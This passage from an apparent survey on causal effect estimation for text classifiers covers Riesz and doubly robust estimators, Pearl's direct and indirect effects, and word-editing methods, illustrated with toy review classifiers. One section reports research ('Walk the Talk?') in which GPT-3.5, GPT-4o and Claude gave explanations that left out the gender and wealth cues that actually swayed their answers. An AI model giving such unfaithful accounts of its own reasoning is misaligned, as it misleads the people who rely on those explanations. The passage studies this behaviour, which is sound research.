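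### Comparing a word's effect on the label with the classifier's reliance

*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) estimates how much a word affects the label, then trains a classifier to give the word that much influence. It assumes that the writer's intention shapes both the word and the rest of the text, and that annotators choose the label by reading the whole text. Under these assumptions, the rest of the text accounts for all the confounding between the word and the label.

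The paper's simplest estimator, called "Direct", trains a classifier on the labels, compares its output with and without the word in each text, and averages the difference. This average is exactly the classifier's direct reliance on the word. However, it is a biased estimate of the word's effect on the *label* if the classifier has learned to use the word as a stand-in for other words.

A correction uses the classifier's errors on the existing texts. Suppose again that people label the reviews according to M1's probabilities and the classifier is M2. The Direct estimate for "Spielberg" is 0.6. Among reviews with only the name, 20% have a positive label but M2 returns 0.8, an error of −0.6. These reviews are 10% of the collection and have a weight of 5, so they contribute −0.3. Reviews with only "superb" are also 10% of the collection. Their error is +0.6 and their weight is −5 because they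 lack the name, so they contribute −0.3 too. M2 makes no average error on the other reviews, so the whole correction comes from these mismatch cases. The corrected estimate is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which is the name's true effect on the label.

This estimator is called *doubly robust* because it is unbiased if either the classifier or the weights are correct. But the weights require dividing by a probability, and if that probability is close to zero, a small error in it produces a huge error in the weight. Bansal and Sharma therefore train a network to produce the weight α directly, by minimizing the average of

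α(text)² − 2(α(text with the word) − α(text without it)).

For the invented reviews, the minimum is at the same weights as before, 1.25 and 5 with the appropriate signs. The method is named after the Riesz representation theorem, which guarantees that such weights exist. Its advantage is that it avoids estimating the probability and then dividing by it.

To test the estimators, Bansal and Sharma built a dataset with a known effect. They put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of online comments, choosing the word to match a property of the comment in 99, 95 or 90% of cases. They then redrew the toxicity labels so that "Treated" raised the probability of "toxic" by 10, 30 or 50 percentage points. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for a true effect of 50. "Propensity" is the doubly robust estimator with weights from estimated probabilities. DistilBERT is a smaller version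 of BERT.

| Comments that break the pattern | BERT: Direct | BERT: Propensity | BERT: Riesz | DistilBERT: Direct | DistilBERT: Propensity | DistilBERT: Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 | 17.0 | 61.9 | 15.6 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 36.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 |

With about 7,000 training comments, 1% is only about 70 comments, and at that level the Riesz estimator was accurate with BERT but not with DistilBERT. The propensity estimator did worse than no correction at every level of overlap. Some of the small errors may understate how inaccurate the estimates were, because overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out in the average. The 1.4 in the first row, for example, has a spread of 3.4 over three training runs, which is too large for an average of three absolute errors.

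Bansal and Sharma also give figures for real features, so the classifier's reliance can be compared with the effect on the label. In IMDB reviews, they replaced written ratings of 7, 8 or 9 with a marker. Adding or removing the marker changed a BERT classifier's output by 72 points, while the Riesz estimate of its effect on the label was 53 points. For the word "kill" in a subset of online comments, the figures were 18.5 and 15.8. Bansal and Sharma conclude that ordinary training gives both features too much influence. For "kill", this conclusion depends on the estimator, since the propensity method put the effect on the label at 36 points, about twice the classifier's reliance. The true effect is unknown, but the propensity method did poorly on the artificial data, which is a reason to prefer the Riesz estimate.

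### Training the classifier to respect the estimate

One way to impose the estimated effect is to penalize the classifier during training by the squared difference between its direct reliance on the word and the estimate. For their main results, Bansal and Sharma instead create new training texts by adding or removing the word, and change some of the labels. Suppose that adding a word should raise the share of positive labels by 30 percentage points, and that 60% of the texts without the word are negative. They would add the word to all the texts without it and relabel a random half of the negative ones as positive. In training, each new text counts a tenth as much as an original.

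On IMDB, this raised accuracy on negative reviews with a high written rating from 6% to 15%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 89%. Setting the target effect to zero raised accuracy on these reviews to 33%, also without lowering overall accuracy. Deleting the ratings raised it to 79% but reduced overall accuracy, also to 79%. The classifier trained to match the estimate still misjudged 85% of these reviews, which suggests that it continued to rely heavily on the rating.

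Choosing the texts to relabel at random also sets only an average effect. A rating of 8 may determine how a vague review is classified and make no difference to an enthusiastic one, but the new labels don't reflect this difference.

Researchers can also use the same estimator to look for bias in the labels themselves. In the online comments, "guys" had almost no estimated effect on the toxicity label, although 58% of the comments with the word were labelled toxic. The estimated effect was 15 points for "racist" and 22 for "gay". Bansal and Sharma suggest that the figure for "gay" may reflect annotator bias. It could also be too high because the method failed to account for hostile language that often appears in the same comments.

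### How much does "love" matter?

In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) apply the method to the word "love" in IMDB reviews. Reviews containing the word are 18.4 points more likely to have a positive label than reviews without it. They estimate that the word's effect on the label is 2.9 points.

CausalSent is a network with a shared language model and two outputs, one for the sentiment and one for the Riesz weight. It creates the missing version of a review by either putting "love" at the beginning or masking the word wherever it occurs. Frees and Pollack trained the network with three strengths of the penalty that ties the classifier to the estimated effect, and the estimates ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 points. This range shows only how sensitive the estimate is to that setting, so it is not a margin of error.

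Their own tests suggest a much larger margin. They put an unrelated word such as "artichoke" in front of some reviews and changed labels to give it a known effect. Using the training procedure they later chose for "love", they obtained these results:

| True effect | Average estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.387 | 0.113 |
| −0.25 | −0.319 | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
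| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The smallest error is 5 points, more than the estimated effect of "love", which is 2.9 points. The error may be smaller for small effects, which the tests did not include, but the tests give no reason to trust the 2.9 estimate to within a point or two. They do support the weaker conclusion that much of the 18.4 points comes from other words.

The method is also fragile. With a more complex sentiment output and the same training procedure, the network estimated an effect of +0.099 when the true one was −0.5. Frees and Pollack say their model cuts Bansal and Sharma's error by a factor of two to three, to between 10 and 22% of the true effect. They compare it with the DistilBERT results at 1% overlap, which had errors of 31 to 59%. This is reasonable because CausalSent also uses DistilBERT, but Bansal and Sharma's errors with BERT were only 2 to 27%. The 10 to 22% also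 comes from a different training procedure from the one used for "love", which gave errors of 20 to 28%.

Frees and Pollack acknowledge that their data violate the overlap assumption, because long reviews are nearly all unique. The treatment is also loosely defined. Their examples of reviews with "love" include ones that contain "beloved", "thriller-lover" and the film title *Love Actually*. The average effect over such different uses is bound to be smaller than the effect of "I loved this film".

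IMDB's labels pose a further problem because they come from the reviewers' own star ratings, and adding "love" to a finished review does not change its stars. Both studies assume that the label depends only on the text, as it would if an annotator had read the review and labeled it. At best, the 2.9 points measure how much the word should change a reader's guess about the rating when the rest of the review stays the same. They do not measure how the classifier responds to the word.

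### What the description of the remaining text leaves out

All these estimates depend on a summary of the rest of the text, whether ten neighbouring words or the output of a language model. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) examines what happens when the summary misses something. The outcome in its framework is a reader's response, such as whether someone finds a passage hateful, but the mathematics also applies to a classifier's output.

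They divide each text into *focal* language, the word or property whose effect we want to know, and *non-focal* language, which is everything else. The *isolated effect* is the average change in the outcome when the focal part changes and the non-focal part has the same distribution in both conditions. This is an average of direct effects. The *natural effect* also includes the contribution of whatever non-focal language usually accompanies the focal part. For M1 and "Spielberg", the natural effect is 0.36 and the isolated effect is 0.

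The isolated effect depends on which texts we average over. For M4 and "Spielberg", it is 0.3 over all reviews but 0.12 over the reviews that contain the name, most of which also have "superb". The second average has an advantage when overlap is poor, because it requires only that the contexts in which the name appears also occur without it.

Two quantities describe how good a summary is, and smaller values are better for both. *Fidelity*, σ², is the mean squared error when we predict the outcome from the focal word and the summary. *Overlap*, ν², is the mean of the squared weights. (As a name for this quantity, "overlap" is a little confusing, since a *high* value means that there is little overlap.) The bias from whatever the summary omits is at most

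σ × ν × C_Y × C_D,

where C_Y and C_D express how much the omitted language would improve the prediction of the outcome and change the weights.

In the toy example, if we ignore "superb" when estimating M1's reliance on "Spielberg", every review has a weight of 2 or −2, so ν² = 4. The prediction from the name alone has σ² = 0.0576, so σ × ν = 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. Adding "superb" would remove all of the prediction error, so C_Y = 1. It would also raise ν² by 56%, to 0.8 × 1.25² + 0.2 × 5² = 6.25, and C_D is the square root of that proportional increase, 0.75. The bound is then 0.48 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.36, which equals the bias we calculated earlier, though in general the bias may be smaller than the bound.

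The example also shows that a better description can reduce overlap. Including "superb" lowers σ² from 0.0576 to 0 but raises ν² from 4 to 6.25, because the more we know about the rest of a review, the better we can guess whether it names Spielberg. If the description records that the review discusses *Jaws*, its director's earlier films and his long partnership with the composer John Williams, the name is almost certain to appear, and the few similar reviews without it get enormous weights. A description that leaves out these details has better overlap, but the estimate then includes their influence.

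Lin and colleagues combine the two measures in a *robustness value*, the size of the estimated effect divided by σ × ν. It indicates how strong the omitted influences would have to be to put the sign of the estimate in doubt. For M1 with "superb" left out, the value is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the omission is just strong enough to account for the whole estimate. A researcher who didn't know about "superb" would have to judge whether an omission of that strength was plausible.

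In a test with Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues generated artificial counts of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the effect of each category. As they increased the number of other categories in the summary from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects. As expected, fidelity improved and overlap got worse, but the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap.

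The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared the estimates with a clinical trial's result. The focal part was the drug the writer had taken, and the outcome was whether the writer reported losing more than 5% of their weight. The test is therefore about adjusting for text, not about the effect of a word. Most estimates had the right sign, but all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. A detailed summary from the language model MPNet had much worse overlap than any other summary. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved overlap, left fidelity about the same and moved the estimate into the trial's confidence interval. The same happened with RoBERTa.

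To judge whether a robustness value was high enough, Lin and colleagues left out information they knew was relevant. Hiding the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" considerably weakened one of their best estimates, but its lower bound stayed positive. That bound accounts for omitted language but not sampling error, so it does not make up for the wide confidence intervals.

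### When a text contains several words of praise

Even a perfect estimate can make an important word look unimportant. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimated the effects of sentiment words on the labels of Kindle reviews and grouped the sentences by their other sentiment words:

| Surplus of other words with the same sentiment | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
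|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

If a sentence calls a film "excellent and marvelous", a match without "excellent" still contains "marvelous" and is probably positive too. This is the same redundancy as in M4, but here it is in the human labels. The true average effect of "excellent" in such sentences is small, so a better estimator would not help. A method that treats every word with a small effect as spurious could therefore discard "excellent".

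Cheng and colleagues propose ranking words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, the two quantities that Joshi and colleagues used to distinguish "Titanic" from "not". Both are about what would have happened to the same sentence without the word or with it, so even a randomized experiment cannot determine them without a further assumption. Cheng and colleagues assume that a positive word never makes a label more negative. If p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of a positive label with and without the word in a given context, then

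necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

The remedy is only partial because the numerator in both formulas is the ordinary effect. If "excellent" turned 80% of the sentences that are not already positive into positive ones, its effect would be 0.56 in a context where p₀ = 0.3 and 0.24 where other praise has raised p₀ to 0.7. Sufficiency would be 0.8 in both contexts, but necessity would fall from 0.65 to 0.26. If people labelled reviews according to M4's probabilities, both measures would be zero for "Spielberg" in any review that already contains "superb". Averages over many sentences can still help, because the method averages sufficiency over negative sentences, which usually contain less praise.

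The evidence that this ranking finds the right words is mixed. An earlier workshop paper by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, used the words that Wang and Culotta's annotators had marked. It measured what share of the words chosen for removal were in fact spurious:

| Words ranked by | IMDB | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
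|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 0.348 | 0.445 | 0.421 | 0.625 |
| Necessity and sufficiency alone | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.289 | 0.611 |
| Effect, with a trained word classifier | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.553 | 0.736 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, with a trained word classifier | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.632 | 0.750 |

Without the trained word classifier, the new measures did slightly better on the two review datasets and worse on the two toxicity datasets. If the candidates were only the words the annotators had marked, choosing at random would score about 0.34 on IMDB and 0.54 on Kindle, so none of the methods would beat chance on Kindle.

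The later paper reports better results for identifying words, with an area under the curve above 0.8 in the best case, but a language model produced the reference labels, which were then checked by hand. The paper's main test was to train a classifier on one dataset and apply it to another. The new method had the highest accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons, often by a point or less. It also changes how the classifier is trained, by pulling a sentence's representation towards a version without the supposedly spurious words, so these gains can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

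Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation breaks their assumption. Adding "excellent" to "this film is not" makes the sentence more negative, and in such cases the formulas no longer give the exact probabilities. Questions about a classifier's decisions don't require the assumption, because the classifier can be run on both versions of the text.

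## What if changing one word would change the others?

If a reviewer had decided to name Spielberg before she started writing, she might have chosen grander adjectives and added a paragraph about *Jaws*. Single-word edits leave out these changes. To measure the effect of her decision, we also have to change the other words as she would have.

### Four effects of naming a director

Suppose an editor tells a reviewer, before she starts, either to name Spielberg or to leave him out. Let B₁ be 1 if she would use "superb" after the first instruction and 0 if she would not, and let B₀ be the same for the second instruction. As before, f(A, B) is the classifier's output and E is an average, here over reviewers. Pearl defined four effects in 2001 and restated them in simpler notation in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014). For this example they are:

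| Effect of the name | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | E[f(1, b) − f(0, b)] | Only the name. The adjective has the same value b in every review. |
| Natural direct effect | E[f(1, B₀) − f(0, B₀)] | Only the name. Each reviewer keeps the adjective she would have used without it. |
| Natural indirect effect | E[f(0, B₁) − f(0, B₀)] | Only the adjective. It changes as if the reviewer had named Spielberg, but the name stays out. |
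| Total effect | E[f(1, B₁) − f(0, B₀)] | Both. |

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. In Pearl's aspirin example, one patient takes aspirin only if he gets the drug, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on him is zero, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, and adding the drug alone does nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix his aspirin intake at a dose that lets the drug work.

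A natural effect compares the same person's outcome under two conditions. If a reviewer didn't mention Spielberg, her review contains the adjective she uses without his name, so we can measure the direct effect by inserting the name and running the classifier again. But the indirect effect requires the adjective she would have used if she had named him, and we can't get that from the classifier.

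Averages are easier. If nothing influences both the decision to name Spielberg and the choice of adjective, the reviews that name him show how often the other reviewers would have written "superb" had they named him too. For a classifier that uses only these two words, Pearl's *mediation formulas* then give both natural effects:

natural direct effect = Σ_b [f(1, b) − f(0, b)] × P(B = b | A = 0)

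natural indirect effect = Σ_b f(0, b) × [P(B = b | A = 1) − P(B = b | A = 0)].

The first formula averages the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the adjective occurs in reviews without the name. The second leaves the name out of the reviews and changes only how often the adjective occurs.

### Three accounts of the same reviews

At least three accounts of how people write would produce exactly the shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10% in the invented collection:

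- **The name leads to the adjective.** Half the reviewers name Spielberg. Of these, 80% go on to write "superb", compared with 20% of the others.
- **An opinion leads to both words.** Half the reviewers like the film. Those who like it use each word with probability 0.887, and those who don't use each with probability 0.113. Neither word influences the other.
- **The adjective leads to the name.** Half the reviewers write "superb". Of these, 80% go on to name Spielberg, compared with 20% of the others.

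M1, which computes 0.2 + 0.6B, has a direct effect of zero for "Spielberg" in all three cases. If the name leads to the adjective, telling every reviewer to name him rather than leave him out raises the share of reviews with "superb" from 20% to 80%. M1's mean output rises by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the indirect and total effects are both 0.36. In the other two cases, the instruction does not affect the adjective, so both effects are zero. Pearl notes that conventional regression methods would miss these zero effects in the third case, because the two words remain correlated when the adjective leads to the name.

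The 0.36 is omitted-variable bias if we want to measure M1's direct reliance on "Spielberg", but under the first account it is also a real effect of the reviewer's decision.

No collection of reviews, however large, can tell us which account is true, because all three predict the same shares. Running M1 on the reviews doesn't help, since it computes its output from the words we already have. An experiment on reviewers would help. If we randomly told half of them to name Spielberg and half to leave him out, the first account predicts that 80% and 20% would write "superb", while the other two predict 50% in both groups. A second experiment, with instructions about "superb", would distinguish the other two. (A reviewer who names a director on request may not write like one who chose to, so even this evidence would be imperfect.)

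Without such experiments, researchers have to rely on judgement. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, built causal models of the attributes in a collection of celebrity photographs, using a language model as the expert on which attributes influence which. Gender and smiling were correlated in the photographs, and they kept an arrow from gender to smiling because social expectations might explain the correlation. Age and gender were also correlated, but they treated this as an accident of the collection and modelled the two as independent. Both decisions are defensible, but the photographs alone could not have justified either. Researchers know the true causal relationships only if they generate the texts from their own causal model, as in the LIBERTy benchmark.

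The choice of account affects all four models except M2:

| Effect of "Spielberg" | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct, without "superb" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Controlled direct, with "superb" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Natural direct, if the name leads to the adjective | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Natural indirect, if the name leads to the adjective | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
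| Total, if the name leads to the adjective | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Total, under the other two accounts | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the controlled direct effects are the same under every account. Even M4's natural direct effect depends on the account. If the name leads to the adjective, only 20% of reviewers would write "superb" if told not to mention Spielberg, so the name usually makes a difference. Under the other accounts, 50% would, so the natural direct effect falls to 0.3.

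Comparing existing reviews that have the same adjective is also a risky way to measure a direct effect. Pearl warns that selecting cases with equal values of a mediator does not disable the path through it, and can create new correlations. Suppose that naming Spielberg and liking the film both make "superb" more likely, and that the classifier also responds to "masterpiece", which people write only if they like the film. Among reviews with "superb", those that don't name Spielberg are more likely to come from people who liked the film, so they contain "masterpiece" more often. The name then seems to lower the classifier's output. Editing the reviews avoids this problem because the edits leave "masterpiece" unchanged.

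### When the parts exceed the whole

For M3, the natural direct effect of 0.3 and the natural indirect effect of 0.18 add up to the total effect of 0.48. For M4, the total effect is also 0.48, but the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.84.

To see why, suppose that 20% of reviewers would write "superb" whatever the editor told them about Spielberg, 20% would never write it, and 60% would write it only if they named him. For M4, the three groups then contribute as follows:

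| Reviewers | Share | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "superb" | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never write "superb" | 20% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Write "superb" only with the name | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

In the last group, either the name or the adjective alone would raise the output by 0.6. When the reviewer adds both, the output rises by only 0.6. The sum of the two effects therefore counts this group's rise twice, and the excess is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

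The excess comes from the interaction term I, which is −0.6 for M4 and zero for the other three models. If the name leads to the adjective, then

total = natural direct + natural indirect + I × (P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0)).

For M4 this is 0.48 + 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a model returns 0.8 only when both words are present, the direct and indirect effects instead add up to less than the total. Its natural direct effect is 0.12 and its natural indirect effect is zero, but its total effect is 0.48. Most of this total requires both changes at once, as with the patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin.

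Pearl gives a different formula, which holds in every case. The total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. For M4, the reverse indirect effect is zero, because the output stays at 0.8 if we keep the name in a review and let the adjective change as if the name had been removed. So the total effect is 0.48 − 0 = 0.48.

Some researchers avoid the discrepancy by *defining* the indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect. For M4 that would be zero, even though changing the adjectives alone raises the output by 0.36. Pearl objects that this definition measures a change in the wrong direction. He interprets the difference between the total and the natural direct effect as the part of the response that would be lost without mediation, and the natural indirect effect as the part that mediation could produce by itself. In M4,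 removing the path through "superb" would leave the total effect unchanged, but that path alone would produce three quarters of it, so reporting a single "share due to the adjective" would be misleading.

### What each effect is good for

If a film studio plans to insert its director's name into every finished review that lacks it, the relevant average is the natural direct effect.

The indirect effect is useful to someone who wants to hide a word from the classifier. Pearl's example is a law that forbids employers to ask about gender. If they have no other way to find out, any remaining gender difference in hiring is due to differences in qualifications. Similarly, if the name "Spielberg" leads to the adjective and we mask the name in every review before the classifier runs, any remaining difference in its output between reviewers told to name him and those told not to is the natural indirect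 effect. This effect is 0.36 for M1 and M4, 0.18 for M3 and zero for M2.

The total effect matters when a group's texts differ in many words. Suppose belonging to a group makes writers use "superb" in 80% of their reviews instead of 20%. M1's mean output for their reviews is then 0.68 instead of 0.32, even though the reviews never mention the group. An auditor who checked only for direct reliance on group names would miss this difference. A discrimination lawsuit, however, may depend on the direct effect. Pearl quotes an American court ruling in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same".

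Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. In another of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly but also reduce the risk of it by preventing pregnancy, which can lead to thrombosis. Similarly, if an editor forbids the word "superb", an enthusiastic reviewer will probably write "masterpiece" instead. A classifier that gives both words the same weight would then return the same output, so the total effect of the ban would be zero even though the classifier relies directly on "superb".

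Pearl values the pill's direct effect because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect depends on factors such as marital status that affect a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. Direct reliance is similarly stable when reviewers' habits change. If naming Spielberg raised the share of reviews with "superb" only from 40% to 60%, M1's total effect would fall from 0.36 to 0.12, but its direct effect would still be zero.

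### Why *Walk the Talk?* measures direct effects

The choice between direct and total effects matters in practice when researchers check a language model's explanation of its own answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the concepts that such explanations mention with the concepts that influence the answers in *Walk the Talk?*. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders but kept the ages, traits and skills the same, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, in only 30%. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

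Their causal diagram allows concepts to influence each other and to share causes, so each concept has both a direct and a total effect. They chose the direct effect because they expect an explanation to mention concepts that directly influenced the answer, not those that influenced it only through another concept. Suppose that age affects which skills a candidate has, and the model responds only to skills. An explanation that mentions skills but not age would then be accurate, but a comparison with total effects would penalize it for omitting age.

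To estimate the direct effects, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and then change or remove one at a time, leaving everything else as it was. They measured how much the distribution of answers changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which of them was "generally incompetent". The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. What the men were doing had an effect of only 0.03 and came up in every explanation.

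On 30 questions about social stereotypes, Matton and colleagues found a correlation between effects and mentions of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The examples of unmentioned influences are stronger evidence, because each is based on 50 or more answers to the same question.

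Holding the other concepts fixed, however, can make a correct explanation look unfaithful. This happens when either of two concepts is enough to produce an answer, as in M4, and the explanation mentions both. The paper acknowledges that its method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggests changing several at once.

A direct effect also includes whatever the model infers from the concept. One of GPT-3.5's explanations reasoned that a 54-year-old candidate probably had more work experience, which the question did not mention. Experience is not a mediator in the text here, because changing the age changes no other words. If the inference affects the answer, it is part of the direct effect of age. (Studying such steps would require interventions on the network's components.)

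### Does a direct effect depend on the list of concepts?

Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects, arguing that a concept's direct influence depends on which other concepts the researcher has listed. For example, a classifier might decide whether the person in a photograph is young. If youth is the only concept on the list, all of its influence is direct. If we add grey hair and glasses, some of that influence becomes indirect, because age affects both. If we could list every visible feature that age affects, youth would have no direct influence. Its total influence would be the same in all three cases.

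They did not build the complete list, but they compared the results with and without influences between the listed concepts. Among people classified as young, they estimated the probability that making the person old would change the classifier's output to "old". This probability was 0.972 when hair and glasses changed with age and 0.966 when they did not. The difference was larger for makeup and a classifier of attractiveness. Among young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the result with an estimated probability of 0.410 if it could also affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if it could not. The argument is logically sound, but in these examples most of the influence was direct in both calculations. One likely reason is that "old" still covered wrinkles and other unlisted signs of age.

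The argument applies equally to concepts in text. Suppose that the reviewer's opinion leads to both "Spielberg" and "superb", with the probabilities given earlier, and that M3 is the classifier. Changing the opinion from dislike to liking raises the probability of each word by about 0.775, and M3 adds 0.3 for each:

| Concepts and words listed | Direct effect of the opinion | Indirect effect | Total effect |
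|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Opinion, "superb" | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Opinion, "superb", "Spielberg" | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The zero in the last row is correct. An opinion is not an input to the classifier, so it can affect the output only through words.

Words, however, are the classifier's inputs, so we can list all of them, and nobody has to decide which mediators to include. Suppose the name leads to the adjective. If we list only "Spielberg", its direct effect on M3 is 0.48. Adding "superb" reduces the effect to 0.3, which is the name's coefficient, so adding every other word in the review doesn't change it further. The objection therefore doesn't apply to direct reliance on words as long as every other word stays fixed.

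The effects that Matton and colleagues measure depend on how the text is divided into concepts. In a question about a patient who had collapsed, GPT-4o listed her mental status on arrival and her refusal of further treatment as separate concepts. Their effects for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.32 and 0.10. A different list might have combined them as "the patient's behaviour", and an edit to that concept would have changed both passages. Neither list is wrong, but the effects can be interpreted only alongside the list used to measure them.

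Total effects depend on the causal account. M1's total effect for "Spielberg" is 0.36 under one account and zero under the other two, and no amount of text can show which account is right. Bjøru and colleagues say that the causal structure has to come from expert knowledge. Even with the structure fixed, their data could only place the probability for makeup between 0.401 and 0.442, and they needed further assumptions to get the single value of 0.410. Causal Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs, also depend on an assumed causal graph.

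### When the label comes before the words

Bjøru and colleagues point out that a classifier's input always causes its prediction but rarely causes the true attribute. A photograph, for example, does not determine the age of the person in it. Likewise, a reviewer who has decided to give a film nine stars writes a review to match, and the crowdworkers who used "not" because the task called for a contradiction had the label before they wrote their sentences.

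In such cases the label is a common cause of the words. For example, in the account where an opinion leads to both words, the label could be that opinion. Telling a reviewer to write "superb" would not make her like the film, so the word has zero effect on the label, but M1's direct reliance on "superb" is still 0.6.

We can also find the label's effect on the output by imagining that the reviewer had held the opposite opinion and written accordingly. For M1, M2 and M3, the mean output would change by 0.6 × 0.775, or about 0.46. The change is the same for M4, because at least one of the words appears in 98.7% of reviews by people who like the film and 21.3% of the others, and 0.6 times the difference is also about 0.46. So this intervention shows that all four classifiers can detect the reviewer's opinion equally well, but not which word any of them uses.

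The face classifier shows a similar gap. Making a person old changed its output from "young" to "old" with probability 0.972, which shows mainly that it can recognize age. When Bjøru and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, grey hair changed the output with probability 0.318 and glasses with probability 0.002. These two figures are better evidence of what the classifier responds to. However, the generated pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have raised the figure for grey hair.

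## Can a word be changed without changing anything else?

An edit can alter more than intended, as with the grey hair in the generated photographs. M1 to M4 ignore everything except the two words, but a real classifier also processes whatever the edit leaves behind or puts in. Here are five ways to remove the adjective from "Spielberg's direction is superb":

| Edit | Possible result | What the change in output measures |
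|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Spielberg's direction is. | The effect of "superb" compared with nothing, plus the effect of breaking off the sentence |
| Mask symbol | Spielberg's direction is ▢. | The effect of "superb" compared with a symbol that may have no learned meaning |
| Neutral substitute | Spielberg's direction is recognizable. | The direct effect of "superb" compared with "recognizable" |
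| Word proposed by a language model | Spielberg's direction is brilliant. | The average direct effect of "superb" compared with words that suit the rest of the sentence |
| Rewrite by a large language model | Spielberg directs the film competently. | The effect of the praise, plus the effects of any other changes |

In the toy example, B = 0 means only that "superb" is absent. In a real sentence, something takes its place, even if only a gap, and the direct effect depends on what that is. A sentiment classifier's output would probably fall much further if we replaced "superb" with "dreadful" than with "recognizable". A measured direct effect therefore means little unless we know what replaced the word.

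The neutral substitute is the only edit in the table that keeps the sentence whole and makes the alternative explicit. But somebody has to choose the substitute, and "recognizable" may itself sound faintly positive. Averaging over several substitutes makes the result less dependent on any one choice.

### When the edited text is odd

A network could depend only on the name, like M2, but return 0.5 for any sentence that breaks off. Deleting "superb" would then lower its output from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the network doesn't use the adjective. Deleting "recognizable" from "Spielberg's direction is recognizable" would produce the same fragment and the same drop of 0.3. Subtracting one drop from the other cancels the effect of the fragment and gives 0. Comparing the two complete sentences directly gives the same answer.

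Critics of deletion and masking had long complained that the edited texts are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything the classifier saw in training. They argued that we therefore can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained classifier, because replacing the words caused the output to change.

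Their own objection is that the size of the change depends partly on accidents. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explain its outputs by masking. Each explanation compares the output for a word with the output for the mask symbol alone. The dictionary doesn't contain that symbol, so the output for it depends largely on the random numbers training started from and on the designer's choice of settings. Explanations of two classifiers that agree on every word in the dictionary could therefore give "superb" different scores.

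To compare edits, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from test examples in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask symbol or used an attention mask, which makes the network ignore certain positions. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method for RoBERTa on SST-2. Replacing their numerical representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than the mask symbol did for BERT on the same data. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model regularly lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method.

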